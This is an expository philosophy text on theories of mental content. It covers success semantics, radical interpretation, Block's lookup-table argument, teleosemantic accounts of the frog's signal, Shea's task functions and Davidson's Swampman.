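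The belief that there is water in a glass makes a thirsty person drink from it, which will satisfy her if it holds water. When she has ink on her sleeve, the same belief makes her pour the contents over the stain, which will also work if the glass holds water. Vodka would remove the ink too, so that action alone doesn't determine whether her belief is about water or vodka. Her thirst rules out vodka, which wouldn't quench it, and a wish to water her plants would rule out lemonade. Water in the glass is the condition that would make all these actions succeed, so that is what she believes is there.

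But her success also depends on her other beliefs. If she thinks the glass is nearer than it is, she may knock it over, whatever it holds. The usual answer treats the problem like a set of simultaneous equations. Her belief about water combines with a belief about where the glass is when she drinks, and with a belief about where the plants are when she waters them. The content of her belief about water is whatever makes each action succeed when the other beliefs behind that action are true.

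Even if all of an agent's beliefs are true, something she has never thought about may stop her. In Nanay's example, someone correctly believes that there are cookies in the kitchen cupboard but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. Whyte replies that anyone who acts also believes that nothing will get in the way, and in the cookie case that belief is false. Nanay objects that people often act without any such belief, since not expecting an obstacle is different from believing that there is none. They also try things that they think may well fail. Whyte could define the extra belief as whatever would have to be true for the action to succeed, but then it is trivial that true beliefs lead to success.

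Requiring only that a true belief make success more likely would be too weak, because many other things do so too. A steady hand makes success more likely, but the person's belief about the glass is not about her hand. Nanay instead returns to Ramsey, who never meant his proposal to cover beliefs that people express in words. Nanay applies it only to states that directly guide an action, such as the one that represents where the glass is as she reaches for it. This is more plausible, but it does not explain the belief about water. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that revisions of this kind do not solve the theory's problems.

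### Desires have contents too

Whyte explains the content of beliefs by the satisfaction of desires, but a desire also has content, namely what would satisfy it. The obvious definition of that content is circular. On this definition, a state is a desire for some outcome if the actions it causes would bring about that outcome, provided the beliefs guiding those actions are true. This relies on true belief, which Whyte has already defined by the satisfaction of desires.

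The circle matters because the two definitions together allow badly wrong interpretations. Suppose someone claims that the thirsty person wants gin and believes the glass contains gin. Drinking from the glass would satisfy a desire for gin if the glass contained gin, so the supposed belief fits the definition of belief. Drinking from it would also result in her drinking gin if her belief were true, so the supposed desire fits the definition of desire. Force and mass could be defined jointly because physics relates them to each other in many ways and links them to older terms, such as "acceleration", but here there are only two definitions, which fit gin as well as water.

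Whyte replies that some desires, which he calls basic, get their contents without help from beliefs. The content of a basic desire is the outcome that would make it go away and would make the person more likely to repeat what she did to get it. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, describes such outcomes as the ones that typically result from a desire and quench it, as water but not gin does for thirst. The second condition rules out outcomes like a punch in the stomach, which may end someone's thirst but won't encourage her to repeat whatever got her punched. Both conditions concern what an outcome would do, so a desire could meet them on the first day it exists. Whyte's theory is therefore a role theory, even though it appeals to learning.

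Once Whyte has the contents of basic desires, he uses them to find the contents of beliefs, and then uses those beliefs to find the contents of other desires. But his examples of basic desires raise problems. If someone slips cherries into Prema's handbag while she isn't looking, her desire to have cherries is satisfied, but it doesn't go away and she learns nothing. If she wants to eat real cherries and can't tell them from imitation ones, eating the imitations will make her desire go away without satisfying it.

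Whyte therefore added that the outcome must still have these effects however much the person's perception improved. With better perception, Prema would notice the cherries in her bag and reject the fakes. Anandi Hattiangadi objects that we can't say what counts as an improvement without knowing what Prema wants. This seems right, at least about which improvements matter. Seeing subatomic particles is irrelevant to her desire for cherries, and spotting a fake matters only because she wants real ones. A finer palate might also change what she wants, for example by making her fussy about acidity.

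One could avoid these cases by counting only desires for sensations as basic, since an imitation cherry does satisfy a desire for the taste of cherries. The theorist must then explain how someone gets from wanting a taste to wanting a particular fruit, which is a very different desire.

Chandler raises a problem for Whyte's second step. A belief's truth condition is supposed to ensure success with every desire the belief could combine with to cause action, not only the basic ones. To find that condition, we would already need to know the contents of the non-basic desires, which the third step is meant to supply. Whyte could instead fix a belief's content using basic desires alone. That might be enough for a belief about water, but the belief that there is no largest prime number hardly ever helps anyone satisfy a basic desire.

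### Interpreting the whole person

Another way to deal with the circle is to assign all of a person's beliefs and desires at once and ask which assignment makes the best sense of the person. Donald Davidson proposed a version of this in 1973 under the name "radical interpretation", and David Lewis replied with his own a year later. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that Davidson's interpreter may use only the person's behaviour, while Lewis's may use all the physical facts about the person.

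Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the forces he exerts, the light he absorbs, his physical past, and what would have happened in other circumstances. We then have to "solve for the rest", that is, his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Nobody could do this in practice, but Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind.

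His answer is that they do so through six principles by which people ordinarily understand each other. The rationalization principle is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. More exactly, of all the ways he could have moved, the way he did move should have the highest expected utility given those beliefs and desires. The principle of charity is that he should believe roughly what we would have believed with his evidence, and that his basic values should be broadly like ours. The other four principles concern language. For example, Karl should generally be trying to speak the truth, and the meanings of his sentences should come from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.

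Lewis treats Davidson's problem as part of his own. As Lewis describes it, Davidson starts from the sentences that a speaker, Karl, accepts, and looks for an assignment of meanings and beliefs that makes sense of his accepting them. Lewis suspects that this leaves too many assignments open. He prefers to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, and then the meanings of his words. The evidence for the first step is all of Karl's behaviour, with speech as just one kind.

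Lewis's theory is not a pure role theory, because charity requires interpreting Karl in light of his past evidence and training. In his 1983 postscripts, Lewis also made content depend on others of Karl's kind. Suppose a certain hardware state in a model of pocket calculator stores a particular number in register 17, but a factory defect gives that state different effects in one calculator. Lewis thinks the state still stores that number in the defective calculator, because that is how we interpret it in calculators of that model generally. Likewise, Karl might want fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire. A theorist who thinks a state's content depends only on its role in the individual can't accept this.

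Daniel Dennett judges an interpretation of a system by whether it predicts what the system does. Taking what he calls the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent and predicting that it will do what its beliefs and desires give it reason to do. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and in great detail this way really has beliefs. An observer who knows that a woman is thirsty and that she has seen a glass of water can predict that she will drink, but not the path her hand will take. In a passage quoted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett compares such an observer with a Martian who works out people's movements from physics. The Martian could predict every movement correctly and still be astonished that the other observer's prediction came true, because he would have missed the pattern we describe in terms of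 beliefs and desires.

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A crane's centre of gravity is not one of its parts, but the crane can fall over if its operator ignores it. Dennett notes in *Real Patterns* that some philosophers have attacked the comparison because they think centres of gravity are obviously fictions, and others because they think they are obviously real. The comparison makes clear that Dennett, unlike Whyte, doesn't need to find a separate inner state for each belief.

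### A bet on rain

Degrees of belief are a problem for success semantics. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) describes Ida, who believes a proposition to degree 0.5 and wants money. She may well accept a bet that pays her $500 if the proposition is false and costs her nothing otherwise. Her action succeeds if the proposition is false, so the theory seems to imply that the content of her belief is the proposition's negation. Interpretation theorists can avoid this problem by assigning credences (degrees of belief) from the start, together with utilities, which measure how much a person wants each outcome.

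Suppose that a woman accepts a bet that gains her 10 if it rains and loses her 4 if it doesn't. Let *p* be her credence in rain, and let declining the bet be worth 0. If her utilities equal the sums of money, accepting is better by her lights if and only if

10*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, which means that *p* > 2/7.

So her credence in rain is above about 0.29. But she may not value the money this way. If she has little use for more money but would miss what she lost, the gain might be worth only 3 to her. The condition is then

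3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, which means that *p* > 4/7.

Now her credence must be above about 0.57. Her choice alone doesn't tell us which description is right.

| Credence in rain | What the gain is worth to her | Expected utility of accepting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.6 | Accept |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.9 | Accept |
| 0.4 | 3 | −1.2 | Decline |

The first two rows describe different minds that make the same choice. She might even be sure that it won't rain and enjoy losing money. The principle of charity counts against that interpretation, since hardly anyone wants to lose money for its own sake.

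Further choices can rule out some descriptions. Suppose we also offer her the reverse bet, which gains 10 if it stays dry and loses 4 if it rains, and she would accept either bet on its own. If the gain is worth 10 to her, she accepts the reverse bet only if her credence in rain is below 5/7, so her credence lies between 2/7 and 5/7. If the gain is worth only 3 to her, she needs a credence above 4/7 to accept the first bet and below 3/7 to accept the second. No credence meets both conditions, so we can rule out the second description. In general, she will accept both bets only if the gain matters more to her than the loss.

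We can get more precise values with a coin. If she doesn't care whether she wins on heads or on tails, she thinks them equally likely. We can then offer her bets on the coin and raise the loss until she is indifferent about playing, which is when the loss is as bad for her as the gain is good. Once we have measured her utilities, we can go back to bets on the weather and adjust the stakes until she is indifferent again, which gives us her credence in rain.

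These calculations assume that her credences in rain and in no rain add up to one, that she maximises expected utility, and that neither her tastes nor her credences change between offers. Without such assumptions, each new choice could just as well be evidence that her tastes or credences had changed. The assumptions rule out many interpretations but still leave more than one. As Lewis says, the zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, so doubling all her utilities changes neither what she does nor what we should say about her. Real people also sometimes violate the assumptions. Lewis accepts that when no interpretation fits perfectly, as with a compulsive thief whose desires are confused, several compromises may be equally good.

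A more basic limit is that the calculation assumed that the bet was about rain and that she understood it that way. It measured how strongly she believes something, but not what she believes. Suppose someone interprets her as betting that either it will rain or it is now after the year 3000 and it will snow. Every bet she makes in her life, or could make before the year 3000, will pay out the same on both interpretations. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the lesson of indeterminacy is that there is never a single correct way to settle what people mean and believe. Lewis disagrees about the worst cases. If someone proved to him that two very different interpretations fit all his principles perfectly, he would conclude that he had not yet found all the principles. This expresses faith that the missing principles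 exist, but gives no argument for it. He later added a preference for natural contents over gerrymandered ones. In 1983 he allowed that if the best interpretations do tie, we can credit Karl either with only the attitudes they agree on or, more daringly, with all of them.

### Functions without history

Success semantics may not apply to a frog's signal, because a frog may have no beliefs or desires. A theorist can use functions instead of desires, and take the signal to represent the circumstance in which the tongue strike performs its function. Teleosemanticists look for that function in the frog's ancestry, while others define functions by what a thing does now.

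Robert Cummins defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system it belongs to. The heart's function in the circulatory system is to pump, because its pumping helps explain how the system moves blood around. Nothing in this definition concerns the past. In *Interpretational Semantics*, he applies the same approach to representation. On his view, the kind of mapping that makes Egan's adding machine an adder is enough to make its states represent numbers. The designer's intentions don't matter. If someone has mislabelled the buttons and crossed the wires of the display, the shape "5" still means five to us, but in the machine it may stand for another number. We would find out which one by looking for the mapping that makes the sums come out right.

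A system has many capacities, which creates a difficulty because whether it has made an error depends on which capacity we consider. The frog's signal contributes to its capacity to catch flies, but also to its capacity to fill its stomach with any small thing that moves past it. Swallowing a lead pellet is not a failure relative to the second capacity. Cummins accepts a similar relativity for models. A set of equations may model one system better than another, but he thinks it is a misunderstanding to ask which of the two it really represents. He also distinguishes this kind of representation from the aboutness of thoughts, so his account may be right about adding machines without explaining what makes a person's belief about water.

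On a less permissive view, which Papineau attributes to Abrams and Nanay, a function is an outcome that contributes systematically to the flourishing of organisms in the present world. Catching insects helps frogs to flourish and swallowing lead doesn't, so the frog's signal represents insects or food rather than anything small and dark. Papineau, who defends a historical theory, grants that this view explains as much about present behaviour as his own does. We can use it to work out both that the frog will snap and when snapping will get it fed.

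But this view may let content change too easily. If a new parasite made every living frog unable to digest insects, snapping would no longer help any frog to flourish, and the signal would apparently stop representing food, even though the frogs' eyes and brains worked as before. Defenders could count a longer period as the present, but the longer the period, the more their view resembles a historical one.

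### The lookup table

If behaviour alone fixes content, then two systems that behave in exactly the same way, and would do so in all circumstances, must have the same beliefs. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues against the closely related view that anything able to respond sensibly to whatever is said to it is intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being clever.

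Block imagines a typed conversation that lasts an hour. Only finitely many strings of sentences are short enough to type in that time. A huge team of programmers records every string in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a first sentence, the machine finds all the recorded strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine looks for strings that begin with those three sentences, and so on. If someone types that she is thirsty and has a glass of water in front of her, the machine will suggest that she drink it. Yet Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster. He adds that one could build a robot on the same plan, since a thinker's senses could be limited to finitely many inputs in a given time.

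The most obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block supposes, arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred of them, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a merely possible counterexample refutes the view if the view is about what intelligence is. This seems fair, but since no such machine exists, sensible conversation may still be excellent evidence of thought.

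Another objection is that the machine fails once the conversation runs past an hour. Block answers that the programmers could prepare for any length they liked, and that people can't go on for ever either. Dennett proposes that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in search. Block replies that this gives up the original view, because it adds a condition on what happens inside. He also thinks the condition is hard to state, because human brains may only postpone the explosion long enough to get by. If that is enough, some version of his machine might pass as well.

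A defender of the behavioural view could insist that the machine thinks. Block responds by comparing it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but we stop giving him credit for it once we know how he does it. The machine likewise passes on other people's thoughts. The comparison is persuasive, but it assumes we already agree that the source of the moves matters.

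Block allows that Martians could be intelligent even if their psychological mechanisms were very different from those of humans. He requires only that a thinker's processing have a certain richness, and he admits that he can't say what that richness is.

The example therefore damages some theories of behavioural role more than others. It is a serious problem for Dennett's original test, because treating the machine as a rational agent would predict its replies very well. It is less of a problem for Lewis, because his interpreter knows what is inside Karl, although the principles of charity and rationalization, as he states them, concern only evidence and behaviour. Whyte has the best answer. On his theory, a belief about water is a state that can combine with thirst to produce drinking and with a wish for a clean sleeve to produce rinsing. The machine has a separate recorded string for each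 conversation and no single state that plays this role in all of them, so it has no such belief.

Block thinks that the machine's lack of intelligence does not depend on its replies having come from programmers. He thinks a machine of the same design that came into existence by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, because its processing would be just as simple.

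## Content from history

History-based theorists, unlike Block, think that a system's origin matters to what it represents, if anything. Two systems may work in exactly the same way now, yet only one may represent something, if selection or learning shaped only that one.

### Selected functions

Every healthy heart both pumps blood and thumps, but most people would say that a heart is for pumping and not for thumping. History-based theorists explain this by what hearts did in the past. Pumping kept animals alive, which is why hearts still exist, and thumping contributed nothing. Papineau defines F as a function of a trait if and only if past selection favoured the trait because it caused F. A thing can have a function in this sense and fail to perform it, and Millikan (1995) models misrepresentation on such failures.

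A trait's selected function can be an effect it rarely has. Nearly all sperm die without reaching an egg, but their function is still to fertilise eggs, because sperm exist today thanks to the few that succeeded. A trait can also lose a function. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of penguins' ancestors for flight, but nobody thinks that a penguin's flippers are for flying. Some theorists therefore count only recent selection when they assign functions.

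Most teleosemanticists count learning as a kind of selection. If a rat presses a lever, gets food and then presses it more often, the food explains why the habit survives, so getting food is the habit's function. New items are harder to explain, since they have not yet been selected. Millikan (1989) gives them derived functions, which come from whatever produced them. Honeybees dance to direct other bees to nectar, and the angle of the dance to the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun. Even if no bee has ever danced at exactly 42.5 degrees before, a dance at that angle has the function of sending other bees off at 42.5 degrees from the sun, because that is how the mechanism behind the dance does its job. A new belief, such as the belief that one has bathed in Coca-Cola, could similarly get a function from the mechanisms that form beliefs.

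### From functions to contents

Teleosemanticists get from functions to contents by looking at how one part of a system uses what another part produces. Suppose that a producer generates a state R and that a consumer responds to R with behaviour B. As a first approximation, Papineau gives this formula, which follows Millikan:

R has the content C if and only if C is the condition under which B fulfils the consumer's function.

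The producer and the consumer may be separate animals. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. When they hear the eagle call they look up, which protects them only if there is an eagle about, so the call means *eagle*. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, points out that it would mean this even if most of the calls were false alarms. Suppose looking up reduces a monkey's fitness by 1 unit and missing an eagle reduces it by 1,000. If only one call in a hundred coincides with an eagle, a monkey that responds to all hundred loses 100 units but avoids losing 1,000. Selection will favour looking up because of the one eagle, not because of the clouds and aeroplanes that set off the other ninety-nine calls.

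In the frog, the producer and the consumer are parts of the same animal. The formula then applies as follows.

1. The producer is the frog's visual system, and R is the firing of certain cells. The consumer is the set of mechanisms that shoot out the tongue, and B is a snap in a particular direction.
2. To find the consumer's function, we ask what earlier snaps did that helped to preserve these mechanisms. They got frogs fed.
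3. To find C, we ask what had to be there when the cells fired for snapping to feed the frog in the way it did. The answer is food, in the place where the tongue landed.

On Millikan's theory, R therefore means that there is food in that place. The third step has to specify how earlier snaps succeeded, because a frog could also get fed by luck. An experimenter might give it a worm every time it snapped at a pellet, but its ancestors did not get food by snapping at pellets.

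Millikan adds that a signal belongs to a set of signals that correspond systematically to a set of conditions. A beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive for cover. The time and place of a splash correspond to the time and place of the danger. This systematic correspondence lets the theory assign a content to the bee's dance at 42.5 degrees. The consumer only has to act in a way that suits the condition, without needing to understand the signal, so the theory does not explain one contentful state by another.

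One difficulty is that snapping fed frogs only when the air also had enough oxygen, which R surely doesn't represent. Millikan's interpreters reply that the content includes only conditions specific to R, and the oxygen is there whether or not the cells fire. Infected flies are a harder problem. An insect that carried a fatal disease never helped a frog to leave descendants, and neither did a healthy one with a crow standing beside it, so the signal may have to mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of matching its signals to such a specific condition only if information about it reached the eye, and none does. But a small dark moving shape also makes uninfected food more likely than an empty scene does, so it is not obvious that she can exclude the condition this way.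 Her answer also makes content depend on what the producer can detect, while the original formula mentioned only what the consumer needs.

### Food, insect, or small dark thing

Papineau starts from the same formula and gets a slightly different content. Catching an insect leads to swallowing it, then to digestion and eventually to more frogs, and selection favoured the snapping mechanisms for all of these effects. To pick out one, he uses Karen Neander's idea of a specific function, which is the most immediate effect that a component contributes to the larger system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, not to supply oxygen, because the oxygen supply stops if the lungs fail, even when the heart is working properly. Similarly, the prey-catching system has performed its specific function once the frog has caught an insect, even if the stomach then fails to digest it. So the signal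 represents a flying insect. Papineau used to think the signal's content was indeterminate between *insect*, *stomach filler* and the rest, but changed his mind when he saw how to apply Neander's idea.

Neander's answer is different because she looks at the producer of the representation. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever selection favoured the sensory system for responding to, where responding to a thing means that the thing causes the response. The frog's cells respond to something's being small, dark and moving, but not to its being nutritious. They would still fire at a fly filled with sawdust if it looked and moved the same. Selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity to nutrition that no frog ever had, so the signal means *small, dark, moving thing*. The cells also respond to light on the retina, but Neander's theory excludes light from the content because selection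 favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

Fred Dretske's theory also starts from the producer's side. From 1986 he held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and he tested the idea on some ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north, which in their habitat is also the way down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. This is misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection can't have favoured indicating low oxygen without indicating the field's direction, since the bacteria detect low oxygen only by way of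 the field. Giving them a light detector as well would not settle what they represent, because the function could then be to indicate "magnetic north or dim light".

Dretske concluded that a creature has determinate contents only if it can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. An animal may learn to find peanuts by their smell, then by the rustle of the bag, then by the sight of the person who brings them. Since the list of cues can keep growing, the state they trigger doesn't have the function of indicating any fixed list, and only the peanut stays constant. One might reply that the content is the current list and changes whenever the animal learns a new cue. The requirement also seems to deny determinate contents to inborn perception, including the frog's signal if the frog can't learn to attach it to new cues.

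By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement, but he still thought that only learning gives a state the kind of content that explains behaviour. Suppose an animal has an internal state that occurs when there is a peanut on the left. Reaching left in that state gets the peanut, so conditioning makes the state cause the reaching. The state now causes the movement partly because it indicated where the peanut was. This is a good answer to the worry that the vehicle does all the causing and leaves nothing for content to explain, although it is unclear why evolution couldn't recruit a state for the same reason. Shea thinks that Dretske was wrong to treat learning and evolution differently.

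The disagreement about the frog affects what counts as a mistake.

| What the frog snaps at | *Food* (Millikan) | *Flying insect* (Papineau) | *Small, dark, moving thing* (Neander) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A fly of an indigestible kind | Mistaken | Correct | Correct |
| A moving lead pellet | Mistaken | Mistaken | Correct |
| An experimenter's hand | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |

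The last row describes a real case, since frogs with certain kinds of brain damage do try to catch hands, and even their own limbs. Neander's theory therefore allows for some error, though less than the others do.

Jerry Fodor thought these disagreements showed that the whole approach was flawed. Suppose all flies in the frog's habitat are small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is. A mechanism for catching flies and a mechanism for catching small dark moving things would then have fed frogs equally well, and we could describe the function either way. If the content depends on which description we choose, it depends on us, and the theory is not naturalistic.

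Dropping Fodor's unrealistic assumption doesn't remove the difficulty. Neander imagined antelopes in which selection favoured an altered form of haemoglobin. The new haemoglobin took up more oxygen, so the antelopes could climb to richer pasture, which improved their health and helped them escape predators. Selection favoured it for all of these effects. The frog's mechanism was selected through a similar chain of effects, in which both the look of the prey and its nutritional value play a part.

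Millikan, Papineau and Neander can each reply that their theory picks out one link in the chain. Millikan and Papineau ask what made snapping succeed, and no frog ever benefited from an insect's being dark. Neander asks what the visual system could detect. Both questions have fairly definite answers that don't depend on anyone's interests, but it remains unsettled which question determines content.

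Neander's best argument comes from the science of vision. On mainstream theories of perception, a visual system represents a thing's visible features before it represents anything deeper, such as whether the thing is good to eat. But on Millikan's theory, the frog represents food without representing any of food's visible features. Papineau replies that Neander wrongly assumes that a trait in a healthy animal can't fail to perform its function merely because the surroundings are unhelpful. On his view, a healthy frog can misrepresent when a speck of mud goes past.

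Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is meant to support Neander's side. The kimu are colour-blind animals whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives some kimu a state that is caused by red things and makes the kimu approach them. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, so the snorf miss them and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*. But a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would walk into a crowd of them if someone planted a red flag there. Pietroski and Neander think the state means *red*.

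Millikan accepts the odd result. She asks how else a tortoise could represent something as food, given that nutritional value is invisible. Papineau's reply is more persuasive. He suspects that we imagine the kimu with ordinary vision, which they could use to find apples or avoid blood as well as to climb hills. If they had it, the condition that made all these activities succeed would be the presence of something red, and a consumer-based theory would agree with Pietroski. If the state only keeps them away from snorf, *red* is much less clearly the right answer. Success semantics uses the same method to settle whether a belief is about water.

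The frog may be a poor test case because it does so little with its signal. Some teleosemanticists accept that the signal's meaning is indeterminate. Bergman compares this indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and argues that it doesn't extend to human beliefs. That would explain why philosophers can't agree about the frog, without casting doubt on whether human beliefs have determinate content.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin make the more radical objection that adding a function to a correlation produces nothing true or false. They allow that selection can give a state the job of tracking something and guiding a response, as a sensor in a car can track the light and switch on the headlights. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that Millikan's theory doesn't add a function to a correlation, though they grant that Neander's and Dretske's may. In Millikan's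 theory, the receiver's function determines which condition a signal has to match, and the signal is true if it matches. This defends her against the objection as stated. A critic could still insist that matching a condition is not enough to represent that it holds, but would then have to explain what more is needed.

### Shea's theory

Nicholas Shea's theory keeps the historical functions but changes what has them and how they fix content. He aims to explain the states that cognitive scientists find in brains, and sets aside beliefs, desires and consciousness. Since many parts of the brain send signals back and forth, he doesn't require a separate producer and consumer, and starts instead from what the whole system achieves.

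For Shea, a task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly and that some past process has stabilised. A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A ball that shakes itself might reach the bottom of a rough crater from many starting points, but reaching the bottom is not a robust outcome in Shea's sense, because the ball shakes in the same way whatever happens to it.

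An outcome is stabilised if it contributed to the evolutionary success of systems of that kind, or to the system's learning to produce it, or to the survival of the individual organism. Earlier teleosemanticists recognised selection and learning, and Shea adds survival. *E. coli* bacteria swim straight until they detect a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, and then tumble into a new direction at random. Tumbling has kept a particular bacterium alive, which is part of the reason it is there to tumble again. An organism can therefore acquire functions from its own recent past, whatever happened to its ancestors. (Shea also counts outcomes that a designer intended, but these do not help to explain where content first comes from, since designers already have contentful states.)

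Shea ties functions to history because almost any outcome would help an organism in some circumstances, so a theory based only on possible benefits would assign far too many functions. A future benefit also can't explain why the organism behaves as it does today. In a reply to critics, Shea adds that robustness and stabilisation tend to occur together in nature. Stabilising processes favour outcomes that a system can achieve reliably, and a good way to achieve them is to compute with internal states that stand in useful relations to the world.

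The simplest useful relation is correlation. A state carries correlational information about a condition if the state's occurrence changes the probability of the condition. To show how this leads to content, Shea describes a small device that moves along a line. An internal register *r* varies with the device's position, and another, *t*, starts out at random values. When the device happens to stop at a power source and recharges, *t* becomes fixed at its current value. A third register holds the difference,

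δ = *t* − *r*,

and δ controls the wheels. Suppose the power source is at position 10 and the device is at 3. Then δ is 7 and the device moves forward, slowing down until δ reaches 0. If someone pushes it to 12, δ is −2 and it moves back. Reaching the power source is a robust outcome, and a simple kind of learning has stabilised it, so it is a task function.

The registers correlate with many things. If a lamp at one end of the bench makes the light fade steadily along the line, *r* correlates with brightness as well as with position. To choose between these, Shea asks which correlations explain, without appeal to any others, how the device performs its task. The correlation with brightness explains the device's success only if we add that brightness correlates with position. The correlation with position explains it directly, so *r* represents position. By the same reasoning, the frog's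 signal represents a nutritious flying object. Its correlation with little black things doesn't explain why frogs got fed unless we add that such things tend to be nutritious.

The content is still partly indeterminate, because the fixed value of *t* correlates equally well with *power source* and with *place worth reaching*, and both explain the device's success equally directly. Shea thinks a theory should leave the content of such a simple system indeterminate between the two. Some critics think his conditions for representation are too easy to meet. For example, a plant that closes its flowers when it gets either cold or dark produces a minimally robust outcome, though it would also need internal states of the right kind to count as representing anything.

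### Structural correspondence

Shea thinks that some systems use a different relation, the one between a map and the ground. Points on a map stand for cities, and distances between the points match distances between the cities. More exactly, there is a structural correspondence between a relation V on some vehicles and a relation H on some things in the world if and only if there is a mapping *f* from the vehicles onto the things such that, for any vehicles *v*₁ and *v*₂,

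V(*v*₁, *v*₂) if and only if H(*f*(*v*₁), *f*(*v*₂)).

On a suitable map, V might be *within five centimetres of* and H might be *within five kilometres of*.

Structural correspondences are far too common to produce content by themselves. We can pair four coins in any way with four mountains and say that one coin "outranks" another if and only if its mountain is taller. This relation on the coins corresponds perfectly to relative height among the mountains, but the coins don't represent anything. The eagle, leopard and snake calls of vervet monkeys correspond just as trivially to how high off the ground each predator usually is, and nothing suggests that the monkeys use this correspondence.

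A correspondence therefore fixes content only if the system exploits it. The relation between the vehicles must affect the system's processing and behaviour, and the match between that relation and the one in the world must help explain how the system performs its task function.

Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region with "place cells" that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. This firing only correlates with location, and the cells are not laid out in the brain like a map, but cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. Before a rat sets off, its place cells often fire in a sequence that matches the route it is about to take. The evidence suggests that rats plan with these sequences, and Shea supposes for simplicity that a rat tries out several that end where it once found food and follows the shortest. Following a sequence of six cells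 rather than nine gets the rat to its food sooner, but only because cells that activate each other stand for places that are close together. The rat exploits this correspondence, so the cells' activating each other represents that the places are near each other.

It is still disputed how useful the notion of structural representation is. Artiga (2026) connects it with Frank Ramsey's idea that beliefs are maps we steer by, and argues that on any interpretation it is unclear whether structural representation can play the role recent writers have given it. The rat example at least shows that a relation between vehicles can matter to behaviour in a way that the coins' ranking does not.

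### What the two families share

Papineau's account of human belief is very close to success semantics. He takes a desire's content to be the effect for which selection or learning preserved the desire. Like Whyte, he then derives the truth conditions of beliefs from the satisfaction of desires, and he faces the same difficulties. Theories of signalling that developed from David Lewis's work on convention have the same structure, since they take a signal's truth condition to be the circumstance in which the receiver's response serves the receiver's ends.

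In consumer-based teleosemantics, as in these theories, content therefore depends on a state's effects and on when those effects lead to success. The only difference is that the past determines what counts as success. The two approaches often assign the same content, and both Whyte and Papineau will say that thirst is a desire for water. But suppose that selection preserved a craving because it led people to consume sugar, and that an artificial sweetener now quenches the craving and encourages people to have more. The sweetener satisfies the desire on Whyte's original definition, but not on Papineau's if getting sugar is the craving's specific function.

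Relying on the past makes unusual desires hard to explain. Someone may want to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, and neither evolution nor learning has ever rewarded anyone for that. Papineau can say that the concepts in this desire got their contents from their part in more basic beliefs and desires, and that people can recombine them freely. Whyte needs a similar account for desires that aren't basic, so neither theory has an advantage here. Papineau's theory does add an explanation of why there are creatures with beliefs and desires at all. His opponents can accept that explanation as biology and deny that it has anything to do with what beliefs and desires are.

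Neander and Dretske are further from the role theorists. They start from the idea that a state represents what causes it or what it indicates, and add a historical condition. Their starting point is closer to Fodor's view than to Whyte's. So whether content depends on the past is a separate question from whether it depends on a state's causes or its effects.

| Theory | Facts that fix a state's content | Content of the frog's signal |
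|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The condition that explains how the consumer's responses succeeded when selection or learning preserved it | Food |
| Papineau | The condition in which the resulting behaviour achieves the consumer's specific selected function or, for beliefs, satisfies desires with historical contents | Flying insect |
| Neander | What selection favoured the sensory system for responding to | Small, dark, moving thing |
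| Dretske (1988) | What the state has the function of indicating; learning must supply that function if the content is to explain behaviour | None that explains the snap, if the frog did not learn it |
| Shea | The correlations or structural correspondences that directly explain how the system performs a task function | Nutritious flying object |
| Success semantics | The condition in which actions satisfy the agent's desires, whatever the history of those desires | None, if frogs have no desires |

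## A duplicate with no history: Swampman

The usual test of history-based theories is a story that Donald Davidson published in 1987. He imagines standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation, and nobody can tell the difference.

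Davidson thought there would still be a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. He also can't mean *house* by the sound "house", because he never learned the word in circumstances that would give it that meaning, or any other. Davidson therefore couldn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his sounds or have any thoughts.

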